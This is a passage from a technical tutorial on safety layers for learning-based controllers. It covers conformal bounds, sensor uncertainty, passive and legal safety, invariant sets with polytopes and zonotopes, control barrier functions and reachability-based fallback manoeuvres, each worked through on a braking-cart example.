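where a larger β gives more confidence. The interval is narrow where there are many data and wide where there are few, so the layer is automatically cautious in unfamiliar states. The guarantee then has two parts: with a chosen probability the true dynamics lie inside the interval everywhere, and if they do, the robust proof applies. Schoellig and colleagues list what the engineer must supply in advance, including a noise model and a kernel, which encodes how smoothly the function varies. They warn that a related method, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident when its assumed form is wrong. A Gaussian process with too smooth a kernel has the same weakness: it can report a narrow interval around a wrong prediction.

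Conformal prediction does not assume a particular error distribution. The engineer sets aside n recorded runs, computes each run's largest deviation from the model and sorts these deviations from smallest to largest. For a failure rate ε, the bound is the deviation at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 runs and ε = 5%, this is the 95th deviation. A new run stays within the bound with probability at least 95% if it is exchangeable with the recorded runs, meaning that the joint distribution of all the runs does not depend on their order.

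A reinforcement learning agent tends to violate this condition because, as its policy changes, it visits states and tries actions that are rare in the recordings. Updating the bound during training doesn't automatically solve this. Hashimoto and colleagues prove their result for a set fixed in advance, with independent data for each stage of the computation. They don't claim the guarantee when the layer reuses the same data to search for a set and then enlarge it, and they describe that procedure as a practical template.

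### Measurement errors and hidden obstacles

So far the layer has had access to the exact state. Real sensors have errors, so each measurement is consistent with a set of possible states, and an action is safe only if it is safe from all of them. Suppose the cart's measured state is (5, 4), with errors of up to 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s. The worst possible true state is (4.9, 4.1), and with a disturbance of ±0.2 the largest allowed action falls from −1.46 to about −1.78 m/s².

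The next measurement may err in the other direction and make a safe state look unrecoverable. If the layer then can't approve any action, it should use full braking, the fallback it has already verified. It can also narrow the set of possible states by keeping only states that fit both the new measurement and the previous prediction. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), this requires knowing only the observations and the executed actions, not the policy.

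Data sheets don't provide error bounds for cameras and neural networks. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei et al., 2024) uses conformal prediction to calibrate a detector that draws boxes around obstacles. In each of about 400 sample environments, the method finds how much the boxes must be enlarged to cover the real obstacles from every sampled robot position. It then enlarges all boxes by a suitable quantile of these amounts. With 99% confidence over the random draw of calibration data, the enlarged boxes miss part of an obstacle in at most a fraction ε of new environments.

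The method uses the worst position in each environment, not the average, because larger boxes change the robot's route, so it sees the obstacles from positions that the original route never passed through. In 100 new simulated environments, a version that averaged over positions exceeded its permitted error rate at every level tested, while the worst-position version stayed below it. The guarantee covers only static obstacles in environments drawn from the same distribution as the samples.

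Calibrating a sensor does not help with areas it cannot see. The layer has to assume that a hidden area may contain an obstacle, which limits the speed. If the cart's sensor reaches 5 m, the cart must always be able to stop within 5 m, so even without disturbances it may not exceed about 4.5 m/s. For cars, a gentler emergency stop also increases how much of the road the layer has to treat as blocked, because the stop takes longer and other vehicles could occupy a larger area by the time it ends. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses a deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and caution.

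### Requirements that a system can meet among other people

A robot cannot rule out every collision when others move, since someone may run into it while it stands still. Designers therefore often choose a weaker requirement. Under passive safety, the robot must be at rest in any collision that occurs. Mitsch and colleagues prove that a robot with braking power b can achieve this if, while moving, it keeps a distance of more than

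v²/(2b) + V·v/b

from obstacles whose speed is at most V. The second term is the distance an obstacle can cover while the robot brakes. If a person walks towards the cart at 1 m/s, the cart needs 4 + 2 = 6 m at 4 m/s, and (5, 4) is no longer safe.

Passive safety permits a robot to stop directly in front of a moving forklift. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stricter version, passive friendly safety, in which the robot must leave the other party enough room to react and brake. The stricter version requires further assumptions about the forklift's brakes and its driver's reaction time.

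*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) aims for legal safety, meaning that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The rules act as the disturbance bound, so the safety layer doesn't have to brake at every green light in case another car runs a red one. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by a language model, uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to check compliance with traffic rules, and the set of all their legal movements to exclude collisions. Legal safety is a reasonable requirement for assigning blame, but it doesn't protect passengers from a driver who breaks the law. An engineer who expects such drivers has to include their behaviour in the model and accept that the car will drive more slowly.

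### When the bound turns out to be wrong

If W is too small, the measured next state will eventually fall outside the predicted set. Suppose the layer with w̄ = 0.2 executes −1.46 m/s² at (5, 4). It predicts a speed between 3.17 and 3.37 m/s after half a second. If the measured speed is 3.5 m/s, the real acceleration was −1 m/s² and the disturbance was 0.46 m/s², more than twice the bound.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) uses the safety proof to derive monitors for such deviations. At each step, the monitor checks whether some combination of allowed disturbance and sensor error could explain the new measurement. If so, and if the controller leaves enough margin for sensor errors, the system is still in the safe set.

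Sensor errors make small violations hard to detect. With speed errors of ±0.1 m/s, the acceleration computed over one period is uncertain by ±0.4 m/s², so a monitor that compares only two measurements can confirm a violation only when the computed disturbance exceeds 0.6 m/s². It can miss a constant disturbance of 0.46 m/s² indefinitely. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add an estimator that also uses earlier measurements. Over four periods the uncertainty falls to ±0.1 m/s², which is small enough to confirm that this disturbance is a violation.

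Whether the layer can still guarantee safety depends on what went wrong. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback preserves safety if the monitor catches a bad command before it reaches the motor. A deviation in the physics, however, can be detected only after it has moved the system. Their proof of recovery for this case assumes that the fallback was already acting when the deviation began, which a real monitor cannot ensure. In the example, the cart is now 3.125 m from the wall and moving at 3.5 m/s. Full braking would stop it in 3.06 m if the disturbance vanished, but if the disturbance continued at 0.46, the cart would hit the wall at about 1.6 m/s. Braking is still the best action, but it is not guaranteed to prevent a collision.

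Some safety layers are designed to react earlier. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) presents a method that measures the uncertainty in a learned model's prediction of the next state and halts the robot if the filter cannot keep this uncertainty below a threshold. Halting works for a robot arm that can stop safely, but not for an aircraft in flight.

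The layer can also continue with a larger bound if the system is still far enough from failure. If the same deviation had occurred one metre further back, the cart would have had 4.125 m left. With w̄ = 0.5 it needs 4.08 m to stop, so it would still have been inside the safe set for the larger bound. A layer with a precomputed set can do this only if engineers have stored sets for several bounds. Engineers initially choose the new bound by judgement. As Lützow, Urbano and colleagues point out for modified systems, it has no statistical guarantee until enough new measurements support it.

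## Using a precomputed invariant set: containment checks and control barrier functions

Once engineers have a robust safe set, the layer needs only a quick test at runtime: it checks whether every possible next state lies in the set. On the cart without disturbances this gives the exact answer. At (5, 4) the next state is v′ = 4 + 0.5a and d′ = 3 − 0.125a, and it lies in Ω* if v′²/4 ≤ d′. Multiplying out gives

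a² + 18a + 16 ≤ 0,

so the largest allowed action is −9 + √65, or about −0.94 m/s². Anything larger takes the cart out of the maximal safe set, so no correct method can allow more.

The hard part is constructing the safe set offline. For most systems, engineers can't derive it by hand, and they also have to store it in a form that the safety layer can test quickly.

### Computing the set backwards

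The classical method starts from the constraint set C and repeatedly removes states in which the system cannot stay. Let Pre(Ω) be the set of states from which one action is enough to reach Ω, whatever the disturbance:

Pre(Ω) = {s : there is an allowed a with f(s, a, w) ∈ Ω for all w ∈ W}.

The iteration starts from Ω₀ = C and computes Ω_{k+1} = Ω_k ∩ Pre(Ω_k). If a round removes nothing, every remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the set, so the set is robust control invariant by definition. It is also the maximal safe set, because the iteration removes only states from which failure is unavoidable.

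For the cart, Ω_k contains the states from which it can avoid the wall for k periods. At 4 m/s, the smallest distance in the set rises from 0 to 1.75, 3, 3.75 and 4 m over four rounds, then stays there. If the cart's top speed is 10 m/s, the iteration ends after ten rounds.

Stopping the iteration early can leave unsafe states in the set. After two rounds it still contains the state (3.5, 4), from which the cart cannot stop. For other systems the iteration may never end. *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020) replaces the dynamics with a directed graph and searches the graph, but its approximations also contain unsafe states and reach the true set only in the limit.

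Engineers can instead start from a small safe set and add the states that can reach it. For the cart, the starting set could be all positions at rest. After k rounds, the set contains every state of Ω* with a speed of up to k m/s. Each of these sets is safe, so stopping early only makes the layer conservative. The method in *On the computation of invariant sets for constrained nonlinear systems* suits this approach. It uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, to find a subset of Pre(Ω) with a known error bound. For linear systems, *On the Computation of Viable Polytopes for Linear Systems*, by Gao and Lygeros, gives an algorithm whose set is control invariant at every step, so an interrupted run still returns a usable set.

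### Polytopes

For linear systems, programs usually carry out the backward iteration with polytopes. A polytope is a bounded set described by finitely many linear inequalities,

P = {s : Cs ≤ q}.

In this formula C is a matrix, not the constraint set. Each row of C, with the matching entry of q, describes a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. If the dynamics are linear, s′ = As + Ba + Ew, and the limits on the actions are also linear, Pre(P) is a polytope too. To compute it, the program tightens each inequality by the worst-case disturbance, substitutes As + Ba for the next state and eliminates a.

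The cart's maximal safe set has a curved edge, so a polytope can only approximate it. A good choice has its corners on the curve at whole speeds, at (0, 0), (0.25, 1), (1, 2), (2.25, 3), (4, 4) and so on. The edges between them are

d ≥ (2k + 1)v/4 − k(k + 1)/4, for k = 0, 1, …, 9.

Full braking for one period moves each edge exactly onto the next lower one, so the polytope is control invariant. With the bounds 0 ≤ v ≤ 10 and d ≤ 30, it has thirteen inequalities. At (5, 4) it allows actions up to −1 m/s², only 0.06 m/s² lower than the limit without the approximation.

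Polytopes are harder to compute in higher dimensions, because eliminating the action combines inequalities and their number can multiply in every round. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) tested a classical polytope algorithm on a linear model of a chain of five inverted pendulums, with ten state variables. The algorithm had not finished after 24 hours, while a method that uses zonotopes found a safe set for the same system in about a second. The polytope algorithm was computing the largest safe set and the zonotope method only a set inside it, but the difference in time is decisive for a designer who needs any usable set.

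### Zonotopes and the method of Schäfer and colleagues

A zonotope is a set of the form

Z = {c + Gλ : every λᵢ lies between −1 and 1}.

The vector c is the zonotope's centre, and the columns of the matrix G are its generators. In the plane, two generators span a parallelogram and three usually span a hexagon. The description stays short in high dimensions. For example, a 20-dimensional box has about a million corners but only 20 generators. Linear maps also take little computation, because the program only multiplies c and G by a matrix. To add two zonotopes, it adds the centres and puts the generators side by side in one matrix.

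Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff (2023), in *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, use zonotopes to find a safe set and its controller together. They look for the largest robust control invariant zonotope that satisfies the constraints both at and between decisions. For a nonlinear system this problem is non-convex, and a solver can get stuck far from the best solution, so they solve a series of easier problems instead.

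1. They start with a guess, a zonotope centred on a state in which the system can rest. A method for linear systems usually supplies it.
2. They fix the directions of the generators and let a solver choose only their lengths. The controller uses the same coefficients as the set, so a state c + Gλ gets the action a_c + G_aλ, and the solver chooses G_a as well. With a linear model and an estimate of its error, the problem becomes convex and the solver can find the optimum. They repeat the step from the new set until the volume hardly grows.
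3. Because the error was only an estimate, they then compute a guaranteed enclosure of the next states and check the conditions again. If the check fails, they enlarge the estimate and return to the solver.

Once a round of step 2 has succeeded, later rounds do not shrink the volume, but the check in step 3 may never pass. It passed for 12 of the 13 systems with reported results. The table gives the computing time on a laptop for some of them.

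| System | State variables | Actuators | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 1 | 3.2 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 | 63 s |
| Pendubot (two-link pendulum) | 4 | 1 | not verified |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 2 | 47 s |
| Coupled oscillators | 10 | 5 | 92 s |
| Chain of ten masses | 20 | 10 | 124 s |

These times grow slowly with dimension, which is impressive for nonlinear systems. But the examples with eight or more state variables all have at least one actuator per two state variables, and the one failure has a single actuator for four. A system that can push on each of its parts is easier to keep in a set, so the results do not show that a 20-dimensional robot with few motors would be as easy to keep in one.

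The shape used to represent the set also affects its volume. On one system, Schäfer and colleagues' zonotope had 14% more volume than the ellipsoid from an earlier method. On the jet engine, an earlier polytope with 24 faces was larger than their zonotope, partly because their linear model could not exploit helpful nonlinear effects. In *Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis*, Schäfer and Althoff replace the linear approximation with a polynomial one and report better results, especially in higher dimensions. Zonotopes are also symmetric about their centre, so they fit badly into asymmetric sets such as the cart's.

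Bugs in the software that computes the set are a separate risk. According to Hellwig and colleagues, researchers have formally proved only parts of these zonotope methods, and no practical tool yet offers a proof from start to finish.

### The containment test

At runtime, the layer encloses all possible next states in a zonotope with centre c and generators G. For a linear system, c comes from the current state and the proposed action, and G comes from the disturbance set. The layer then checks whether this zonotope lies in the stored polytope Cs ≤ q.

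Take a single row Cⱼ of the matrix. For a point c + Gλ of the zonotope, the left side of the inequality is

Cⱼc + (CⱼG₁)λ₁ + (CⱼG₂)λ₂ + …,

where Gᵢ is the i-th generator. Each λᵢ can take any value between −1 and 1 independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every λᵢ has the sign of its coefficient, and then each term equals |CⱼGᵢ|. The whole zonotope satisfies the inequality exactly if this largest value is at most qⱼ. For all rows together, the condition is

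Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q,

where 1 is a vector of ones, which adds up the entries of each row. Krasowski and colleagues use this test in their benchmark, and Schürmann, Klischat and colleagues, in *Formal Safety Net Control Using Backward Reachability Analysis*, use it to compute the region in which a fallback controller works.

With disturbances of ±0.2 m/s², the cart's full braking is sure to remove only 0.9 m/s per period. The corners of the polytope then belong at multiples of 0.9 m/s, on the curve v²/3.6 = d. The inequality that matters at (5, 4) is −d + 1.75v ≤ 2.7. The next states have the centre (3 − 0.125a, 4 + 0.5a) and a single generator (−0.025, 0.1), so the test becomes

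−(3 − 0.125a) + 1.75(4 + 0.5a) + |0.025 + 0.175| ≤ 2.7.

The left side is 4.2 + a, and the layer accepts actions up to −1.5 m/s². The exact limit for this disturbance is −1.46.

The test needs a few multiplications per inequality and no search, so its running time is easy to bound. If the layer rejects the action, the controller stored with the set supplies a safe one. For linear dynamics, the layer can also find all the actions it may allow by solving the same inequalities for a, as in the example.

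### What limits the test

The test requires the safe set as a list of inequalities, but scalable methods produce it as a zonotope. Converting the zonotope into inequalities takes a lot of computation, because a zonotope with p generators in n dimensions can have up to 2·C(p, n − 1) faces, where C(p, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the p generators. Schäfer and colleagues use 5n generators, so the maximum is 20 faces for two state variables, 2,280 for four, about 285,000 for six and about 5 billion for ten. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation of the set extends to larger systems, but their layers do not because of this conversion.

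A layer can avoid the conversion by comparing the two zonotopes directly. Let c₁ and G₁ describe the next states and c₂ and G₂ the safe set. The next states lie in the safe set if there are a matrix Γ and a vector γ with

G₁ = G₂Γ, c₂ − c₁ = G₂γ and |[Γ, γ]|1 ≤ 1.

These conditions require that the small zonotope can be built from the generators of the large one without using any generator beyond its full length. Standard software can search for Γ and γ quickly by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions. Some zonotopes that lie in the safe set still fail the conditions. Schäfer and colleagues point out that deciding containment exactly is co-NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for every case is unlikely to exist. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, and Kulmburg and Althoff stress that the difficulty depends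 heavily on how the sets are represented.

New obstacles are a more basic limit on precomputed sets, so Schürmann and colleagues include only constraints such as the maximum speed in their offline computation. For the cart, d can stand for the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the stored set still applies if someone moves the wall between runs. But if a box falls onto the track 2 m in front of the wall, the state jumps from (5, 4) to (3, 4), and no stored set can help. For motion in a plane, polytopes and zonotopes are also limiting because they are convex. They cannot have holes or dents, so a single set cannot surround a pillar, and the designer has to combine several sets or give up part of the floor.

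### Control barrier functions

A containment check intervenes only when the agent's next action would take the system out of the set, and then it may have to correct the action sharply. Control barrier functions make the correction gradual. The designer chooses a function h that is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it, and the layer limits how fast h may fall, with a stricter limit as the system gets closer to the edge of the set.

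The usual form assumes that the dynamics are linear in the action, ṡ = f₀(s) + g(s)a, as they are for many vehicles and robots. The rate at which h changes is then

ḣ(s, a) = ∇h(s)·(f₀(s) + g(s)a),

where ∇h is the gradient, the list of slopes of h in each state variable. The function h is a control barrier function if in every state of the set some allowed action satisfies

ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a positive constant times h. The minus sign is essential because without it, a layer enforcing the condition would require the margin to grow all the time. Krasowski and colleagues omit the minus sign when they print the condition.

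For α(h) = αh, the condition ḣ + αh ≥ 0 makes the derivative of h·e^{αt}, which is (ḣ + αh)e^{αt}, at least zero. Hence h(t) ≥ h(0)e^{−αt}, so a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0. *Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear System Safety Control* (Choi, 2023) also gives a geometric argument based on Nagumo's theorem. On the boundary of the set h is zero, so the condition requires ḣ ≥ 0 there, and the system cannot cross.

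At each step the layer looks for the closest action to the agent's proposal that meets the condition:

minimise |a − a_agent|² subject to ∇h·f₀ + (∇h·g)a + α(h) ≥ 0 and the limits on a.

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the conditions are linear in a. Small quadratic programs take well under a millisecond to solve on ordinary hardware.

For the cart a natural choice is h = d − v²/4, the distance left over after full braking. Since ḋ = −v and v̇ = a, the rate of change is ḣ = −v − va/2, and the condition becomes

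a ≤ 2αh/v − 2.

At (5, 4) the margin h is 1 m, so a ≤ α/2 − 2. If the agent proposes +2, the layer executes the largest action the condition allows. The table shows what happens when the cart holds this action for one control period.

| α (per second) | Executed action | State after 0.5 s | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 m/s² | 3.19 m, 3.25 m/s | 2.64 m |
| 2 | −1 m/s² | 3.13 m, 3.5 m/s | 3.06 m |
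| 4 | 0 m/s² | 3 m, 4 m/s | 4 m |

With α = 1 or α = 2, the cart can still stop. With α = 4, it coasts for half a second and can then no longer avoid the wall, even though the layer enforced its condition.

### The sampling error

The proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant. A layer with a control period of 0.5 s enforces it once and then holds the action while the state changes. On the cart one can calculate the effect exactly. The margin after one period is

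h′ = h + 0.5ḣ − a(2 + a)/16.

If ḣ = −αh, the first two terms add up to (1 − α/2)h, which is negative for α above 2. This is why α = 4 failed. The last term reflects the change in speed during the period, and is positive when the cart brakes and negative when it accelerates.

No constant α makes this layer safe everywhere at this control period. With α = 2, a cart moving at 1 m/s at a distance of 1.25 m also has a margin of 1 m, and the condition permits +2 m/s². Half a second later, the cart needs 1 m to stop but is only 0.5 m from the wall. Every α, including α = 1, fails close to the wall. When the cart is at rest, ḣ is zero whatever the action, so the condition permits full acceleration at any distance. From 0.1 m away, the cart then hits the wall before the layer acts again.

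The most direct remedy is to put the condition on the next state. Wabersich and colleagues require

h(s′) ≥ (1 − κ)h(s),

where κ between 0 and 1 is the share of the margin that the system may use up in one step. With κ = 1 this is the containment check again, and at (5, 4) it allows −0.94 m/s². With κ = 0.5 the limit is −1.45, and with κ = 0.2 it is −1.78. Full braking never reduces the cart's margin, so a permitted action always exists. The drawback is that the condition is generally no longer linear in a. For the cart it is quadratic, which is harmless, but for a complicated robot the layer may have to solve a harder problem than a quadratic program.

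Alternatively, the designer can keep the linear condition and add a reserve for changes between samples. The last term in the formula for h′ can lower h′ by at most 0.5 m, so it is enough to require h + 0.5ḣ ≥ 0.5. At (5, 4) this allows actions up to −1.5. In states with a margin below 0.5 m, even full braking does not satisfy the condition, but the layer has to brake fully anyway. This is safe for the cart because its set is invariant under full braking.

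A shorter control period also helps, if the hardware permits it. The largest loss from the last term is 2T² for a period of T seconds, so shortening the period from 0.5 s to 0.05 s reduces this loss from 0.5 m to 5 mm. A reserve is still necessary, but it is small enough to ignore when designing the task. Hsu and colleagues refer designers to the theory of sampled-data systems for proofs that cover the time between decisions.

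### Disturbances in the barrier condition

With disturbances, the condition has to hold for every w in W. For the cart with a disturbance of up to ±0.2 m/s², the designer replaces h with d − v²/3.6 and assumes the worst disturbance, which gives a ≤ α/4 − 2 at (5, 4). With α = 2, the limit is −1.5 m/s², slightly stricter than the exact limit of −1.46 m/s².

The worst disturbance is obvious here, but in general it can depend on the action. *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that the program then has infinitely many conditions, one for every possible w. If the dynamics are linear in the disturbances, it is enough to check the combinations of extreme values, but p independent disturbances have 2^p such combinations.

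Abate and colleagues avoid this growth with a property called mixed monotonicity. They split the dynamics into parts that increase and parts that decrease with each variable. This gives a system without disturbances that has twice as many state variables and bounds the original system from both sides. Their quadratic program needs one condition per face of the safe set, however many disturbances there are. It also works when the state is known only to lie within a box of possible values. However, the bounds can be loose, and tight versions of the split are often hard to write down. The method still needs a set that the actuators can keep invariant.

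### Finding a barrier function when actuators have limits

Most of the difficulty is in finding h. For the cart, h = d does not work because ḣ = −v does not depend on the action. Another candidate, h = d − v, requires the cart to stay at least one second from the wall at its present speed. It fails because the set it defines contains states from which the cart cannot stop in time. At 5 m and 5 m/s, for example, h is zero and the condition requires a ≤ −5 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s² of deceleration.

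When this happens, the quadratic program has no solution. Choi mentions that designers can relax the barrier condition so that the program always returns an action, but that action no longer has a safety guarantee. The choice of α can also leave the program without a solution. In Choi's example, a pendulum with limited torque and a quadratic h, every state in the set has a permitted action only if α is at least 0.2. A smaller α would require slowing the pendulum earlier than the motor can.

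Schäfer and colleagues list the usual ways to obtain h. Engineers can guess it from the application, but then it is hard to guarantee that a permitted action always exists. They can derive it from recorded or simulated trajectories, which can take a lot of computation. For polynomial dynamics, they can use sum-of-squares programming, which searches for a polynomial h whose conditions can be written as sums of squares and so can't be negative. This method scales poorly with dimension. Engineers can also build h from a simulated fallback manoeuvre or use a Hamilton-Jacobi value function. Krasowski and colleagues point out that moving obstacles make all of this harder because the safe set then changes with time.

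### Learned barrier functions

A neural network can represent complicated sets, so many researchers train one as h. Like the neural certificate of Henzinger and colleagues, the network can be wrong in places, so it needs verification.

Wang (2023), in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, alternates between training a neural barrier function and verifying it. The verifier divides the state space into boxes and computes bounds on the network's output and gradient over each box. If the bounds don't prove the barrier condition for every state in a box, the verifier splits the box and tries again. Boxes that remain unproved show where the network needs more training data, and the cycle repeats until the proof covers the whole set. For an inverted pendulum, the verified set was larger than those of earlier neural barrier functions. However,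 the pendulum has only two state variables, and the thesis lists scalability as a limitation. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of cells in a grid does.

The verifier also needs some slack in the condition. Consider the cart's exact function h = d − v²/4 at the edge of the set, in a box with speeds between 3.9 and 4.1 m/s. Under full braking, ḣ = −v + v = 0, so the condition just holds. But a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a lower bound on ḣ of −4.1 + 3.9 = −0.2, so the proof fails. Smaller boxes bring the bound closer to zero but never to zero. With h = d − v²/3.6, full braking gives ḣ = −v + 1.11v, and the lower bound in the same box is about +0.23. So a network that matched the maximal safe set exactly might be impossible to verify this way, while one that represents a slightly smaller set passes.

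Training and verification usually use the condition on ḣ, so a verified network has the same sampling error as the cart's formula, and the layer needs the same remedies.

### Turning an invariant set into a barrier function

For linear systems Wabersich and colleagues avoid the search for h by building it from an invariant set. Let Ω be a convex control invariant set with the origin in its interior, where the origin is a state in which the system can rest without any control action. For a state s, let γ(s) be the factor by which Ω has to grow or shrink so that s lies on its edge. The barrier function is

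h(s) = 1 − γ(s).

It is 1 at the origin, 0 on the edge of Ω and negative outside.

If the allowed actions form a convex set containing zero, there is always an allowed action that keeps such an h from falling. For example, suppose s lies halfway between the origin and a point y on the edge of Ω. Some allowed action a keeps the system in Ω from y. Half of a is also allowed, because the set of allowed actions is convex and contains zero. Since the system is linear, applying half of a at s leads to a point in the half-sized copy of Ω, so h does not fall.

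If Ω is a polytope with the inequalities Hs ≤ 1, then γ(s) is the largest entry of Hs, unless all entries are negative, which cannot happen in a bounded set. The condition on the next state becomes

H(As + Ba) ≤ 1 − (1 − κ)h(s) in every row.

This is the containment test with a tighter right-hand side. For example, at γ = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, the next state must lie in a copy of Ω scaled by 0.9. All conditions are linear in a, so the layer solves a quadratic program. Because the conditions apply to the next state, there is no sampling error at the decision times. Similar formulas work for zonotopes and for the sets that a predictive controller defines implicitly.

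The method doesn't apply directly to the cart because none of the cart's rest states are in the interior of the safe set. The cart cannot reverse, so they all lie on the edge v = 0.

Barrier functions can also bring a system back after a disturbance has pushed it out of the safe set, because the condition requires h to rise when it is negative. This works only if the actuators are strong enough to raise h. Outside the cart's maximal safe set they aren't, since full braking only keeps h constant. Wabersich and colleagues give the actuators spare capacity by computing a larger set that is invariant despite an artificial disturbance and using a shrunken copy of it as the safe set. In a simulation of the five pendulums with a copy scaled by 0.9, the layer returned the system to the safe set from outside while the agent proposed random actions. Each decision took 3.4 milliseconds on average, with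 a control period of 100 milliseconds.

They also tested the method on a real electric motor, where the layer has to compute an action every 150 microseconds. The model has two state variables, so they could solve the quadratic program offline for all cases and store the solution as a table of 127 regions, each with a linear formula for the action. Finding the region and evaluating the formula takes at most 28 microseconds. When they lowered κ from 1 to 0.2, the layer intervened earlier and more smoothly, as intended. The motor never left the safe set, so the experiment did not test recovery.

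When the exact program is too slow, a network can approximate h. Wabersich and colleagues tried this for steering a car modelled with six state variables, using a million samples. The approximate layer was only slightly faster, taking 5.47 milliseconds per step compared with 5.95 for the exact one. However, the network's running time is fixed, and parallel hardware can evaluate it much faster. The guarantee is also weaker, because if the network's error is at most ε, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set whose size depends on ε. Engineers must verify this error bound separately.

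## Using online reachability analysis with a fallback manoeuvre

Online reachability analysis can handle obstacles that appear after deployment because the layer constructs a new safety proof at every step, using the current state, the proposed action and the obstacles the sensors detect. Engineers only have to prepare the fallback controller and the terminal set, where the fallback manoeuvre ends.

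For a ground vehicle, the terminal set usually contains the states in which it stands still. Thumm and Althoff, in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, similarly require a robot arm to stop completely before a human is within its range. A drone can hover instead. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a common construction for such systems. The designer takes a control Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that a simple controller can always reduce near the resting state. All states in which this quantity is below a threshold form a set that the system never leaves under this controller.

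### The check at each step

Suppose the system is in state s_k, the agent proposes action a, and the fallback manoeuvre takes N steps.

1. The layer computes a set R₁ that contains every state the system could be in after executing a for one control period, under every disturbance in W.
2. From R₁ it computes R₂, R₃ and so on up to R_{N+1}. Each contains every state the system could reach in one more period under the fallback controller.
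3. It accepts a if none of these sets contains a failure, at or between the steps, and R_{N+1} lies inside the terminal set.
4. Otherwise it continues with the fallback manoeuvre that it verified one step earlier.

The exact reachable sets are usually impossible to compute, so the layer computes over-approximations, which contain the exact sets. If an over-approximation contains no failure states, the exact set contains none either. However, an over-approximation can include failure states that the exact set does not, so the layer can be conservative and reject safe actions.

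The layer also always has a verified action, provided that it has verified a fallback manoeuvre from the initial state. The proof is again by induction. Suppose the layer has a verified manoeuvre from s_k.

- If it accepts a, the next state lies in R₁. The check has shown that the fallback controller leads from every state in R₁ to the terminal set without a failure, so the layer has a verified manoeuvre from the next state too.
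- If it rejects a, it executes the first action of the manoeuvre it already has. The next state lies in the set predicted for that moment, and the rest of the manoeuvre is still verified. When the manoeuvre ends, the system is in the terminal set, where the fallback controller can keep it forever.

In both cases the layer has a verified manoeuvre at step k + 1. The agent can regain control at any step of the manoeuvre by proposing an action that passes the check.

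Step 4 is essential to the proof because a layer that discarded the old manoeuvre and tried to verify a new one could fail, as the new over-approximation might be slightly larger. The terminal set is equally important. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the reachability-based method Black-box Simplex is safe for unlimited time only if its safety controller can recover from all the states the method treats as safe.

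### The cart's reachable sets

In this example, the cart is at (5, 4), disturbances reach up to ±0.2 m/s², and the agent proposes −1.5 m/s². The fallback manoeuvre is full braking. After one period, the cart is moving at 3.35 m/s at most and has at least 3.16 m left. In the worst case, its brakes deliver 1.8 m/s², so it needs 3.35²/3.6 = 3.12 m to stop. The layer therefore accepts the action, with 4 to 5 cm to spare.

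| Time | Controller | Distance to the wall | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | agent | 3.16 to 3.21 m | 3.15 to 3.35 m/s |
| 1.0 s | fallback | 1.71 to 1.91 m | 2.05 to 2.45 m/s |
| 1.5 s | fallback | 0.71 to 1.16 m | 0.95 to 1.55 m/s |
| 2.0 s | fallback | 0.16 to 0.96 m | 0 to 0.65 m/s |
| 2.5 s | fallback | 0.05 to 0.96 m | 0 |

The largest action that passes is −1.46 m/s², the exact limit for this disturbance. The layer is this precise because full braking stops the cart in the shortest possible distance. A weaker fallback would make the layer conservative even if the reachable sets were exact. For example, if the designer limited the fallback to 1.8 m/s² to protect fragile cargo, the worst-case braking would be 1.6 m/s², and a cart at 3.35 m/s would need 3.51 m to stop. The layer would then reject −1.5 m/s² and accept only −1.8 m/s² or less.

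The computation also takes time, during which the cart keeps moving. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) recommends a standard remedy. The designer reserves a fixed time for the computation, and the layer starts its prediction from all states the system could be in when that time ends.

Suppose the cart's layer needs a full period to check an action. While the cart executes −1.5 m/s², the layer checks the next action. It must start from the first row of the table, 3.35 m/s and 3.16 m, so it accepts at most −1.94 m/s². If the check were instant and no disturbance had occurred, the layer would have measured 3.25 m/s and 3.19 m and accepted up to −1.68 m/s².

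### Propagating sets with zonotopes

For a linear system s′ = As + Ba + Ew, zonotopes make these predictions easy. Let the current set have centre c and generators G. If the fallback action a is fixed and the disturbance set is a zonotope centred on zero with generators G_w, the next set has

centre Ac + Ba and generators [AG, EG_w].

The dynamics transform the old generators, and the disturbance adds new ones. For the cart, the disturbance adds the generator (−0.025, 0.1) in each period. After four periods, the distance entries of the four generators are −0.175, −0.125, −0.075 and −0.025, so the total uncertainty in the distance is ±0.4 m, as in the table.

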